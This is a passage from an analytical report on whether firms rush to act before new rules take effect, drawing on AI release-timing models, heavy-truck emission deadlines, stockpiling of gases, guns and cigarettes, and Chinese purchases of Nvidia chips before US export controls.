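Developers often have to decide before they know whether a rule will survive. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) cites California's SB 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on frontier developers but was vetoed in September 2024. Its replacement a year later required only disclosure. The paper also cites a federal order that made developers report on large models, which lasted from October 2023 until January 2025. A developer that had spent money to launch ahead of SB 1047 would have wasted it.

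A developer should therefore compare the cost of hurrying with the expected saving. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the rule arrives on time and avoiding it saves $15 million, a 20% chance of a weaker rule that would cost $5 million, and a 20% chance of no rule. The expected saving is $9 million + $1 million = $10 million. It then pays to bring forward launches planned for up to one month after the deadline, compared with 1.5 months if the full rule were certain, so three launches move instead of 4.5. If the rule is postponed until after the planned launch, hurrying saves nothing, just as if there were no rule.

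Doubt about whether a rule will survive can also delay a rush instead of reducing it. Suppose a developer plans to launch a model one month after the deadline, and a court has a 60% chance of upholding the rule. Hurrying now would cost $10 million. It would save $15 million only if the rule is upheld, or $9 million on average, so it isn't worth it. But the developer could wait for the ruling and hurry only if the rule survives. Even if the late start raised the cost to $12 million, the developer would gain $3 million in 60% of cases, or $1.8 million on average. Waiting works only for activities that a company can still speed up at the last minute. A developer might manage that with a nearly finished model, but not with one that needs three more months of training.

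The probability of a reform can change long before the law does, and Kaplow points out that such a change is enough to alter the value of an investment. If a committee vote raised the chance of a $15 million rule from 20% to 60%, the furthest date would move from nine to 27 days after the deadline.

### Reasons to wait

Some costs of acting early are the same however far the launch moves. The exemption may turn out not to apply, as Massachusetts gun dealers found when the attorney general called their July 20 sales illegal. A developer that launches a model two days before a safety law takes effect may also look as if it has something to hide, and it will have to deal with the same regulator for years. If a developer puts the cost of these risks at $5 million, a $15 million saving falls to $10 million. If it puts the cost above $15 million, it won't hurry. A cost that rises with each month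 the launch moves can't prevent every rush, even if the monthly cost is high, because a launch planned for the day after the deadline has to move by only a day.

Firms may even delay a launch until after the deadline because they hope the rule will be overturned. Suppose a court will rule two months after the rule starts, and a developer would save $15 million if the rule were struck down. Postponing the launch costs $4 million a month in lost sales, or $8 million by the time of the ruling. If the chance that the court strikes down the rule is 50%, the expected saving is $7.5 million and the developer launches on time, but at 60% the expected saving is $9 million and it waits. The number of launches would then drop after the deadline even though none had been brought forward, and an observer could mistake the drop for the aftermath of a rush.

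A new rule can also leave a firm better off, for example by bringing a subsidy or protection from lawsuits. Kaplow illustrates how timing incentives can run in either direction with a change in the tax year from July–June to January–December. Businesses would move activity into a six-month period if the change left it untaxed, and out of it if the change taxed it twice.

### What a rival changes

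The timing model treats each developer as if it had no competitors. Qi's model has two firms developing similar AI systems, and each chooses when to release. Quality rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and a better system does less harm. The first firm to release gets the larger share of the market. In Qi's main example, that share is 70%, and a firm's payoff from releasing at time t is

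e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)) × market share

The first term reduces the value of later income, and the second is quality as a fraction of its maximum. A firm with no rival would release at time 2.40 (in arbitrary units), when quality has reached 91%. With a rival, the critical time is 0.38, when quality is only 32%. Before then, a firm does better to let its rival release first and follow later with a good product. At 0.38, leading and following are each worth about 0.21.

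Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38. The payoffs don't support that, because a tie would give each firm half the market and a payoff of only 0.15. Each would do better to let the other release first and follow at 2.40.

Qi argues that a mandatory wait between announcing a finished model and releasing it, though meant to improve safety, would lower the model's quality. Firms would announce earlier to keep their release date, and development would stop at the announcement because the regulator would be reviewing a fixed version. With a wait of 0.19, firms would announce at 0.19 instead of 0.38, and quality would fall from 32% to 17%.

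The payoffs in the paper support neither Qi's result, which Qi acknowledges depends on development stopping, nor the claim that a wait would otherwise raise quality. If development stops, the wait delays the leader's and the follower's income equally, so it reduces both payoffs by the same proportion and gives neither firm a reason to announce sooner. A firm that led by announcing at 0.19 would earn about 0.12, but could earn 0.21 by following. If development continues and firms may announce whenever they like, they can announce earlier and release the same model on the same day as before. The table shows when the first firm acts.

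| Rule | Announcement | Release | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 0.38 | 0.38 | 32% |
| Wait, development stops (Qi's result) | 0.19 | 0.38 | 17% |
| Wait, development stops (recalculated) | 0.38 | 0.57 | 32% |
| Wait, development continues (Qi's result) | 0.38 | 0.57 | 43% |
| Wait, development continues (recalculated) | 0.19 | 0.38 | 32% |

Whether development would stop depends on how lawmakers write the rule. Qi compares it with drug regulation, where a company can't change the drug while the regulator reviews it. During a waiting period like the one in the California bill, an AI regulator could freeze a model in the same way, or allow security fixes and further training.

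In Qi's model, the wait applies from the start, so neither firm can escape it by releasing early. The paper therefore can't show whether developers would rush to act before a rule took effect.

The payoffs suggest that competition could make the rush before a deadline smaller. If a firm with no rival moved its release from time 2.40 to 2.30, it would lose less than 0.1% of its payoff. A firm in a race that moved its release from 0.38 to 0.28 would lose 22%, because quality is still rising fast then. Developers under heavy competition may therefore have little room to release earlier.

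Rivalry could also spread a rush from one developer to another. In the timing model, a developer that plans to launch two months after the deadline keeps that date, because moving the launch forward would cost $20 million and save only $15 million. If a competitor rushes, and launching after it would cost the developer another $8 million in lost customers, moving the launch would save $23 million, so the developer rushes too.

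## Have firms in other industries rushed to beat a rule?

Firms have often, but not always, rushed to beat a rule whose date they knew in advance. The best evidence comes from heavy trucks. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tightened its limits on truck engines several times, and researchers have studied each deadline, including those that few firms seem to have rushed to beat.

### Heavy trucks before the 2007 standard

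The EPA finalized this rule in 2001, about six years before it took effect. From model year 2007, it cut the limit on soot from new diesel engines by 90% and the limit on nitrogen oxides by more than 90%, though the nitrogen oxide cut was phased in by 2010. According to Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, the EPA expected the rule to add $3,230 to the price of a truck and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Manufacturers and industry analysts expected price increases of $7,000 to $10,000, on trucks that could cost well over $100,000. The technology was also unfamiliar, so trucking companies worried that the new engines would be unreliable. They could avoid both problems by buying a truck with the old type of engine before the rule took effect, and they could keep using it afterward.

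Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins used monthly US sales of Class 8 trucks, the heaviest class, from 1991 to 2015. They predicted each month's sales from the size of the economy, the price of oil, the calendar year and the time of year. They had no comparison group because Canada adopted the same standard at the same time, Mexico followed a model year later, and they judged that car sales respond differently to the economy than truck sales do.

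In the seven months before July 2007, the rule's start date used in the study, dealers sold about 4,450 more trucks a month than the model predicted. In the seven months after, they sold about 5,200 fewer a month than predicted. The excess totals 31,164 trucks, or roughly two months of normal sales, and the shortfall totals about 36,600. The difference between these totals is small enough to be due to chance, as one would expect if buyers had moved purchases forward. The journal version by Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins estimates that the extra trucks would cause environmental damage of up to $118 million over their lifetimes.

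The totals depend heavily on how many months count as part of the rush. Multiplying the paper's monthly estimates by the length of each period gives these figures.

| Months on each side of July 2007 | Excess | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16,800 | 27,100 |
| 5 | 11,200 | 47,500 |
| 6 | 44,300 | 24,000 |
| 7 | 31,400 | 36,500 |
| 8 | 32,700 | 39,400 |

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins call the results robust, and the direction is the same in every row, but the size of the excess varies fourfold. They suspect that oil prices, which rose 66% in 2007, distort the five- and six-month estimates.

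The symmetry is also weaker evidence than it looks. The model behind their graph of unexplained sales gives each calendar year its own baseline, so the unexplained sales within any year must add up to zero. If sales in the first half of 2007 are above the baseline, sales in the second half have to be below it, whatever the cause. A boom that lasted through 2006 would mostly raise that year's baseline instead of showing up as unexplained sales.

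### Six years of notice and four different start dates

*Impact of Engine Regulations on Heavy-Duty Vehicle Manufacturing Employment, Production, and Sales* (Freeman, Robo and colleagues, 2022) compares earlier studies of the same deadline and finds that they disagree even on its date. The rule applied to a model year, and a truck from model year 2006 could reach its buyer in 2007. Sales figures record deliveries, which usually come two to six months after the order.

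| Study | Assumed start | Excess | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERA, a consulting firm (2008) | January 2007 | 119,000 over two years | 183,000 over two years |
| Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018) | July 2007 | 31,000 over seven months | 37,000 over seven months |
| Study for the EPA (2021) | January 2007 | None found | 15,400 over six months |
| ACT Research, a forecasting firm (2022) | April 2007 | 147,000 over 21 months, including some lighter trucks | Assumed equal to the excess |

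Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins find unusually high sales in early 2007, while the EPA's study finds unusually low ones. Dealers sold 87,300 Class 8 trucks in the first half of that year, or 14,550 a month, which is barely above the average of 14,367 for 1991 to 2015. Those months look like a surge only compared with the weak months that followed. NERA's estimates are the largest, but its counterfactual was simply 2% growth a year from 1995, so it counted most of the effect of a strong or weak economy as an effect of the rule.

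Freeman and colleagues made their own estimate by comparing Class 8 truck sales with sales of cars and light trucks, which the rule did not cover. Class 8 sales in the second half of 2006 were 49% higher than this comparison predicted. There was no clear change in the first half of 2007, but sales for the whole year were 23% below the prediction. They argue that a real rush would have caused an immediate shortfall, so the 2007 drop more likely had a different cause. Truck sales tend to fall before a recession, and one began around the end of 2007.

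This doesn't rule out a rush. Trucks with older engines that reached buyers in early 2007 could have delayed the drop. The recession argument also weakens the comparison with cars, because if truck sales fall before car sales do, car sales are a poor guide to what truck sales would have been. Buyers probably did rush, mainly in 2006, but nobody has measured the rush well.

Both sides had an interest in the answer. Three environmental groups commissioned the study by Freeman and colleagues, and one of them, the Union of Concerned Scientists, publicized it in *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers’ Scare Tactic*. The truck and engine makers' trade association has ACT's report on its website.

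Freeman and colleagues also found no clear effect on employment at truck factories, although production of Class 4 to 8 trucks in late 2006 was 65% above their prediction. Hiring data alone would not have revealed the extra production.

### Truck deadlines with little or no rush

Researchers disagree about the previous deadline, in October 2002. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that US and Canadian factories built 20% to 23% more heavy trucks in the six months before it. In FleetOwner's *EPA, GAO Differ on 2007 Emissions*, an official at GAO, Congress's auditor, described a "large pre-buy" and attributed this to a lack of confidence in the new engines. But Freeman and colleagues found that sales in those six months were 21% below what car sales would predict. Both findings could be right if truck sales rose from a very low level but were still weak compared with car sales.

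In 2010, manufacturers had to meet the nitrogen oxide limit in full, and most had to add a new exhaust treatment system to do so. Freeman and colleagues estimate that truck sales were 24% below normal both before and after the deadline. The deep recession at the time could have hidden a small rush to buy early, or left trucking companies without the money for one.

The clearest case without a rush is the 2014 greenhouse gas rule. Freeman and colleagues find no significant change in truck sales before or after it took effect. Kenny Vieth, the president of ACT, dismisses their study in Heavy Duty Trucking's *environmental group says no evidence of truck prebuys*, but he agrees that buyers did not rush in 2014. He points to fuel economy. The new trucks used less fuel, so buying an older model early could cost more than it saved.

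Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins also didn't find similarly strong evidence of a rush before the 1998, 2002 and 2010 standards. That leaves one probable rush, one disputed rush and three deadlines with little sign of one. This set of deadlines is a better guide to how often rushes happen than a list of famous examples, because researchers are more likely to study a deadline after a visible spike in sales than when sales stay flat.

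### The 2027 standard

Another truck standard starts with model year 2027. *Is the Largest Truck Prebuy Ever on the Horizon?* (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2022) reported, more than four years ahead, that ACT was predicting a significant rush. Some fleets later told Heavy Duty Trucking that they had started buying early. Factory capacity then limited how many trucks fleets could buy before the standard. In July 2026, *ECONOMIC TRUCKING TRENDS* (Menzies, 2026) reported that fleets were running out of time to reserve a place on the 2026 production schedule. By September the places had sold out (Fisher, 2026, *Class 8 prebuy window slams shut as 2026 build slots sell out*).

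During this rush, Class 8 truck orders were rising even though US sales in May were 8% lower than a year before (Abbott, 2026, *May Class 8 truck orders climb despite ongoing sales headwinds*).

The rule was also still changing. In July, the EPA proposed keeping the new limit but relaxing some of the requirements that came with it (Lockridge, 2026, *EPA Proposal Could Ease 2027 Truck Costs and Buying Uncertainty*). The final version was still uncertain in early November, and Heavy Duty Trucking's *EPA 2027 Uncertainty Slows Truck Orders* (2026) reports that October orders were about half the usual number because buyers couldn't tell what a 2027 truck would cost. The forecasting firm FTR counted 15,600 orders in October (Guthrie, 2026, *FTR*) and 50,100 in November, as Guthrie reported a month later.

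ACT counted a record 57,100 truck orders in November. The 2026 production schedule was full, so most of these buyers must have been ordering trucks for 2027. ACT attributed the surge to pent-up demand, according to Guthrie (2026), in *ACT*. FTR's October and November figures average 32,850, close to the roughly 31,000 that would be normal for October. Many buyers seem to have postponed their orders by a few weeks, which produced a spike before the deadline without anyone acting early. Someone who knew only that orders had reached a record just before the deadline would probably mistake this for a rush.

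### Stockpiles of gas and guns

In November 2012, the European Commission proposed limiting sales in the European Union of hydrofluorocarbons, gases used mainly in refrigeration and air conditioning. Lawmakers adopted the limits in April 2014. From January 1, 2015, companies needed a quota to put the gases on the market, and the total quota was due to shrink over the following years. The gases keep for years in sealed containers, and imports from 2014 did not count against a company's quota.

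The European Environment Agency, which collects the companies' reports, says imports peaked in 2014 and fell in 2015. It attributes the peak to stockpiling. Importing early did not earn companies a larger quota, because the first allocations depended on sales from 2009 to 2012. That rules out the "race to allocations" that Grainger describes. But we can't tell from annual totals how much of the peak was due to the rule, or how quickly companies used up their reserves.

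Gun makers had less notice before the US assault-weapons ban of 1994. The Senate voted for a ban in November 1993, and the president signed the final law on September 13, 1994. It took effect immediately but exempted existing weapons, so those finished before that date remained legal to sell. Roth and Koper (1999), in *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban*, estimate that production of five groups of assault weapons and their legal substitutes rose from an average of 91,000 a year in 1989–93 to about 204,000 in 1994. That is about 113,000 guns above the average, but a five-year average is a crude estimate of what production would have been without the pending ban, and the total includes guns that the ban didn't cover.

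Roth and Koper found that prices rose by half or more while Congress debated the ban, then fell back. Balakrishna and Wilbur (2021), in *Do Firearm Markets Comply with Firearm Restrictions?*, place the price surge just after the ban, but agree that it didn't last. Dealers and collectors had expected the exempted guns to become scarce, and the extra production helped prevent that. Balakrishna and Wilbur also note that the law's ban on new large-capacity magazines took several years to affect crime because so many were already in circulation.

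### Cutting trees before a woodpecker arrives

The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines in the southeastern United States. Under the Endangered Species Act, a landowner whose trees house the birds may lose the right to cut those trees. The restriction applies to each piece of land when woodpeckers move in, not on a fixed date. A landowner can avoid it by cutting the pines before they are old enough to attract the birds.

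Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. They compared plots by distance from known woodpecker colonies. Owners near the birds were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger. Owners who faced little risk of restrictions provide the comparison, so this method doesn't need a forecast of what would have happened over time. It would be misleading only if land near woodpeckers differed in some other way that made early cutting worthwhile and that the researchers had not allowed for.

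The early logging was pull-forward for the timber market, since the owner would probably have sold the trees eventually. But a later drop in logging could not make up for the woodpeckers' loss, because a pine takes decades to become old enough for a nest. Openly releasing a model before a rule takes effect creates a similar problem, because a later drop in releases would not undo it.

The government later tried to remove the incentive. In 1995 it began offering "safe harbor" agreements in North Carolina, in which it promised landowners that attracting more woodpeckers would not bring more restrictions.

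### Electric cars and the end of a tax credit

Until September 30, 2025, Americans who bought an electric car could receive a federal tax credit of up to $7,500. President Trump had signed the law ending the credit on July 4, less than three months earlier. This was the loss of a subsidy rather than a new restriction, and many of those who hurried were consumers rather than firms, but there are good figures from before and after the deadline.

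Cox Automotive, a company that tracks the car market, estimates that Americans bought about 311,000 new electric cars in the second quarter of 2025, 438,000 in the third and 234,000 in the fourth. The table shows two simple ways to estimate what sales would otherwise have been.

| Assumption about sales without the change | Excess, July–September | Shortfall, October–December | Share paid back |
|---|---|---|---|
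| Same as April–June 2025 | 127,000 | 77,000 | 61% |
| Same as the same quarter of 2024 | 100,000 | 132,000 | 132% |

In the second row, the shortfall is larger than the excess. Pull-forward can't explain the difference, which would come from people who decided not to buy at the higher price. The first row doesn't prove that many of the summer's sales wouldn't otherwise have happened, because some early buyers may have planned to buy in 2026.

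The tax authority also let buyers claim the credit on a car delivered after September 30 if they had signed a binding contract and made a payment by that date. Some of the rush may therefore appear in the October figures, which would make both the excess before the deadline and the shortfall after it look too small.

### How Britain limits a rush on tobacco

Tobacco companies have a financial reason to hurry before a tax rise. In the United Kingdom, they can store cigarettes in an approved warehouse without paying duty. They owe the duty when they release the cigarettes for sale, which officials call clearance, at the rate in force that day. A company that expects an increase can therefore clear several months' supply early at the old rate and sell the cigarettes later at the new price, a practice called forestalling.

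Suppose a company normally clears 100 million cigarettes a month, and duty is about to rise by £20 per thousand. Clearing an extra three months' supply before the rise would save it £6 million. This would mostly be paperwork, since the cigarettes already exist.

Under the Customs and Excise Management Act 1979, the British tax authority can restrict this by setting a period of up to three months during which it may refuse to release more than a reasonable quantity of goods. For tobacco, it bases each company's allowance on how much that company cleared in the past. If the allowance in this example were 100 million a month, the company could not clear the extra supply.

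The allowance is in effect an official estimate of how much each company would have cleared without a rush. The system can detect and limit a rush because officials record every cigarette and a few companies account for most of the trade. But a company that expects a restriction can raise its average by clearing more in earlier months, and one with a good reason to grow has to ask for an exception.

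Growth would be a serious problem for a cap based on past purchases in AI. If a company's chip purchases were doubling every year, its average over the past 12 months would be about 28% below its current rate. A cap at that average would force the company to cut back even if it did not intend to rush. A cap that allowed for growth would need an agreed forecast.

The EPA had a weaker tool before the October 2002 truck deadline. Several engine makers had installed software that turned pollution controls on during tests and off on the road. In a 1998 settlement, they agreed to meet the new standard and not to circumvent the agreement. ENR's *EPA Is Probing Whether Manufacturers Undercut Clean Engine Sales* reports that the agency asked for their marketing material to see whether they were encouraging customers to buy early. Such scrutiny could discourage engine makers from promoting early purchases,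 but it could not stop truck buyers from buying early on their own.

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest phasing in a standard or giving credits for early compliance. Several small price increases give buyers less reason to hurry before any one date than a single large increase does.

### What predicts the size of a rush

| Case | Notice | Before the date | After the date | Basis for comparison |
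|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks, 2007 | About 6 years | 0 to 119,000 extra Class 8 trucks | 15,400 to 183,000 fewer | Statistical models and past trends |
| Trucks, 2002 | About 4 years | Disputed | Sales 23% low, perhaps for other reasons | Past production, or car sales |
| Trucks, 2014 | About 2 years | No clear change | No clear change | Car sales |
| Refrigerant gases, 2015 | About 2 years from proposal | Imports peaked | Imports fell | Annual totals |
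| Assault weapons, 1994 | 10 months from Senate vote | 113,000 extra guns | Prices returned to normal | Average of previous 5 years |
| Pine forests | No fixed date | Earlier cutting near woodpeckers | Habitat takes decades to return | Plots farther away |
| Electric cars, 2025 | 88 days from signing | 100,000 to 127,000 extra cars | 77,000 to 132,000 fewer in one quarter | Earlier quarters |

Whether firms rush seems to depend most on how much they save by beating the rule. The truck rules are the best evidence for this, because the industry and the regulator stayed the same while the cost of the rule changed. The expensive and unfamiliar engines of 2007 probably caused a rush, but the fuel-saving trucks of 2014 did not. Fear that the new product will be unreliable can add to the saving buyers expect, even if the fear turns out to be wrong.

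Goods almost always have to be durable to be worth stockpiling. Trucks, guns and sealed gas keep their value long enough to be used or sold after the new rule takes effect. Cigarettes last only months, but that is long enough to make stockpiling them before a tax rise worthwhile.

Spare production capacity limits how far a rush can go. Gun makers more than doubled their annual output in 1994, while the truck rush of 2026 ended when the production schedule filled up. When capacity is short, a rush may appear in orders but not in sales.

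Longer notice doesn't reliably produce a larger rush. Electric-car buyers had less than three months' notice and increased their purchases by 41% from one quarter to the next, and rifle buyers in Massachusetts needed only hours. Truck buyers had six years' notice before 2007, but by the longest estimate they started buying early only two years ahead. Buying much earlier would have meant replacing trucks that still had years of use left. Notice matters mainly when producers need time to make more of the product. Beyond that point, it may just give lawmakers more time to change the rule.

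## Did buyers of AI chips stockpile before export controls?

Chinese companies rushed to buy chips ahead of US export controls in 2020 and again in 2025, but they received much less than they ordered. An export control requires a company to get a government license before selling certain goods abroad. The United States has used these controls to cut Chinese buyers off from advanced chips in steps, and each step gave them reason to expect another.

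The apparent size of a rush depends on whether one counts orders, deliveries or chips in use. Placing an order costs little, and a buyer that expects to receive only half of what it orders may ask for twice as much as it wants. Deliveries depend on how many chips the factories can make before shipments have to stop. A buyer's stockpile is the chips it has received but is not running. News reports mostly give orders, and company accounts give sales, which are close to deliveries, but there are almost no figures for chips in use.

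### Huawei's 120 days

The 2020 rush was for phone and network chips rather than AI chips. Huawei, the Chinese phone and telecoms company, designed many of its own chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made them. The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019. On May 15, 2020, it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories make to Huawei's designs using US equipment or software (Skadden, 2020).

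The new rule allowed a 120-day window only for delivering existing orders. TSMC stopped processing new Huawei orders on the day the rule was announced and had until mid-September to ship earlier ones (Frumusanu, 2020, *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September*). Huawei therefore had to place any stockpiling orders with TSMC before the announcement.

Huawei seems to have begun stockpiling before the US tightened its sanctions. The Financial Express relayed reports that it had placed a $700 million order with TSMC the week before. The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei Focuses on Semiconductor Stockpiling During US Sanctions Grace Period* quotes an industry expert who thought Huawei must have expected tighter sanctions on the anniversary of its blacklisting. TSMC had begun making more of Huawei's chips for 5G base stations in late 2019, according to *Huawei out-hustles Trump by stockpiling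 chips needed for China 5G* (2020), a Bloomberg report in The Nation Thailand. It eventually shipped more than two million of them before the cutoff. At one point the orders were so large that TSMC executives wondered whether they had underestimated world demand, so even the supplier had trouble telling stockpiling from growth.

The reserve was large enough for base stations but not for phones. Huawei told Chinese phone networks that it had enough parts to keep building base stations through 2021 and beyond. But TSMC delivered only 8.8 million of the 15 million advanced phone chips Huawei had ordered, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind*. In August, with a month of the window left, a Huawei executive said that its phones had "no chip supply" (Fortune, 2020). Huawei had shipped 240 million phones the year before, so it would have needed a very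 large reserve to keep selling them for long.

Part of the rush showed up in Taiwan's exports, which rose 8.3% from a year earlier in August 2020 and 9.4% in September, according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei’s stockpiling of chips drives up Taiwan exports for second consecutive month*. The increase came to about $5 billion over the two months. Taiwan's finance ministry attributed the growth to Huawei's stockpiling and the start of the peak season for electronics, but didn't say how much each contributed. A further US rule in August had extended the restrictions to ready-made chips, so by then Huawei was rushing to stock up on those too.

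### Six days in October 2023

The United States first restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the US company that designs most of the leading AI chips, responded with the A800 and H800, which were weak enough to export legally. On October 17, 2023, the government announced that it would restrict those too. Nvidia (2023) told investors the same day that the rule would take effect 30 days after publication.

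Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu, had already ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia's chips for 2024. *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia had filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was pushing to deliver some of the 2024 orders before mid-November. That would be pull-forward by the seller rather than the buyers.

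Nvidia had less than a week to ship chips before the rule took effect. On October 23 the government told the company that the rule was "effective immediately", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*. Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs* notes that the United States normally gives companies a few weeks to ship goods that customers have already ordered. The change stopped most of the early deliveries.

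Nvidia's accounts suggest that Chinese buyers received few extra chips before the controls. Nvidia's *Segment Information* for August to October 2023 reports $4.03 billion of revenue from customers billed in China, three and a half times as much as a year earlier, but the company's total revenue had tripled. Compared with the average of the previous two quarters, revenue from the rest of the world rose 72%. At that rate, revenue from China would have risen from $2.17 billion to $3.73 billion. The excess is about $300 million, compared with $5 billion of orders for the following year. Even that may be too high, because Nvidia was short of chips and any it sent to China reduced the sales elsewhere that serve as the benchmark. The estimate also leaves out Chinese companies that paid from addresses abroad, which could make it too low.

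Nvidia's sales to China then collapsed. In February 2024 its finance chief, Colette Kress, put China at a "mid-single-digit percentage" of data-center chip revenue, compared with as much as a quarter at one time, Fortune (2024) reported. This drop isn't evidence that people bought early, as it would be with trucks or electric cars, because the rule itself cut sales and would have done so whether or not anyone had rushed.

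### The H20 orders of early 2025

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, came out in the first half of 2024 and complied with the tightened rule. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing that year for the H20 to be banned too, according to Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. In 2025 they asked Nvidia for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, to be delivered by the end of May if possible. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s between January and March.

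The Information compared this with Nvidia's $17.1 billion of revenue from China in the whole previous fiscal year. By that measure, Chinese companies ordered 11 months' worth of chips in three months. But the $17.1 billion counts only customers billed in China. Nvidia later recalculated its revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, and its *Segment Information* for fiscal 2026 gives $25.0 billion for the same year, which makes the orders worth less than eight months of sales. Both totals also include products other than the H20. Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024 for around $12 billion (Nolan 2025, *Nvidia gets a boost from China's DeepSeek ahead of earnings*). At that rate, $16 billion of orders is 16 months' supply.

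Nikkei Asia's figure of more than $12 billion is compatible with The Information's $16 billion because Nikkei counted only three companies' rush orders, while The Information counted all the orders that Chinese companies placed in the quarter. At the 2024 average of $12,000 a chip, a million H20s would cost $12 billion, which fits Nikkei's account. The other $4 billion may have come from smaller buyers or from the three companies' routine orders. Both figures are minimums from anonymous sources, so the match could be partly coincidence.

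On April 9 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell H20s to China, this time with no gap between the notice and the restriction. The table shows what happened to the H20s from order to write-off, using the results that Nvidia (2025) published in May and Kress's remarks in FactSet's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Orders reported for January–March 2025 | At least $16 billion |
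| Sales from January 27 until the license requirement | $4.6 billion |
| Sales Nvidia could not complete by April 27 | $2.5 billion |
| Expected loss of sales in the following quarter | About $8 billion |
| Write-off for unsold stock and supplies on order | $4.5 billion |

The three sales figures add up to $15.1 billion, close to the reported $16 billion, which suggests that the orders were genuine and that Nvidia meant to fill nearly all of them by late July. The match is only rough evidence, because some of the chips sold in February had probably been on order since 2024, and the $8 billion may include orders that Nvidia only expected. The write-off doesn't belong in the sum because it is what Nvidia had spent, or promised its suppliers, to fill orders it could no longer deliver.

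Buyers therefore received at most about 29% of what they had reportedly ordered. Nvidia bore much of the cost of the failed rush. It saved about $1 billion by reusing materials, but it could hardly sell the finished chips elsewhere because everyone "would choose something better," an analyst told Fortune (2025).

Nvidia made the $4.6 billion in sales in 72 days. Whether even that was unusual depends on how much it would otherwise have sold. The table compares those sales with three guesses at normal sales, based on the $12 billion estimate for 2024. The 50% increase in the last row is invented.

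| Assumption about H20 sales without the threat of a ban | Normal sales in 72 days | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 sales spread evenly over the year | $2.4 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 2024 sales all in the last nine months, after the launch | $3.1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| The same, plus 50% growth in demand for AI | $4.7 billion | None |

Nvidia's broader accounts also show only faint signs in deliveries of the rush that is obvious in the orders. Revenue billed to China was $5.4 billion in August to October 2024, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information* for that quarter, and about $5.5 billion in each of the next two quarters. That series shows no rush. Nvidia reported a year later that customers headquartered in China spent $9.7 billion in February to April 2025. That was 54% above their quarterly average for the previous year. This second measure includes Chinese companies that pay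 from abroad, but it also includes gaming chips, and sales had been growing throughout the previous year.

### Fear of a ban, or demand for DeepSeek?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that outperformed many leading American models and was cheap to run. Chinese companies wanted chips to run it on. Nolan, relaying a Reuters report from that February, describes the same surge in H20 orders from the same three companies. The sources attributed the surge mainly to DeepSeek rather than fear of regulation, although they knew Washington was considering a ban.

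There is good evidence that buyers wanted H20 chips to run DeepSeek's models. Tencent began building DeepSeek into its messaging app, WeChat, in February. Smaller firms in health care and education, which don't usually stockpile AI chips, were also buying servers with DeepSeek's models. The H20 is weak for training, but an engineer told Nikkei Asia that its design favors inference, which means running a model that is already trained.

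Accounts of the buying changed after the April license requirement. An executive at a large Chinese technology company told Nikkei Asia that every major company in the sector "had been stockpiling H20 in advance". The Standard's *Nvidia discloses more China risks but CEO praises Trump* also attributes the $4.6 billion of sales to stockpiling. Companies had an interest in both the earlier and later accounts, because admitting in February that they were racing a ban might have hastened it, while saying in May that they had seen it coming reassured customers and investors.

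Both explanations could be true, since DeepSeek may have made companies want more chips and the threat of a ban may have made them want the chips immediately. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish the two effects.

| Evidence | Expected with stockpiling | Expected with DeepSeek demand | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of preparations | Before R1 | After R1 | 2024, according to Nikkei's sources |
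| Requested delivery | As early as possible | In step with new data centers | A year's supply by the end of May |
| Smaller buyers | Few | Many | Some in health care and education |
| Chips idle in storage | Many | Few | No figures |
| Orders once sales resumed | Low until the reserve ran out | High | Almost none |

The delivery date is the best evidence for stockpiling. Even a company whose AI services were growing fast would have little reason to take a year's worth of chips in the spring unless it doubted that it could get them in the summer. A count of idle chips would show whether buyers stockpiled, but it would require access to their data centers. Electricity use or the opening dates of new data centers would be rougher evidence.

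The later fall in orders is weaker evidence of stockpiling than it looks. Nvidia billed $2.8 billion to China in May to July 2025, down from $3.7 billion a year before (Fortune, 2025). The US government then began to license some H20 sales again. In August, Nvidia thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter (AlphaStreet's transcript), but it sold about $50 million (TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4*).

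Stockpiles alone can't explain a drop that large. At $12,000 each, $4.6 billion buys about 380,000 chips, less than five months' supply at the 2024 rate. Even if buyers had installed none of them before April 9, they would have run out around the end of August, unless they had put aside many more in 2024. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November results, the company blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors for the missing orders. Some buyers may also have been waiting for permission to buy a better chip.

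So the three big companies probably tried to stockpile, and DeepSeek probably made the rush larger. It is unclear how much of the $16 billion was due to stockpiling and how much to DeepSeek.

### Did buyers outside China rush too?

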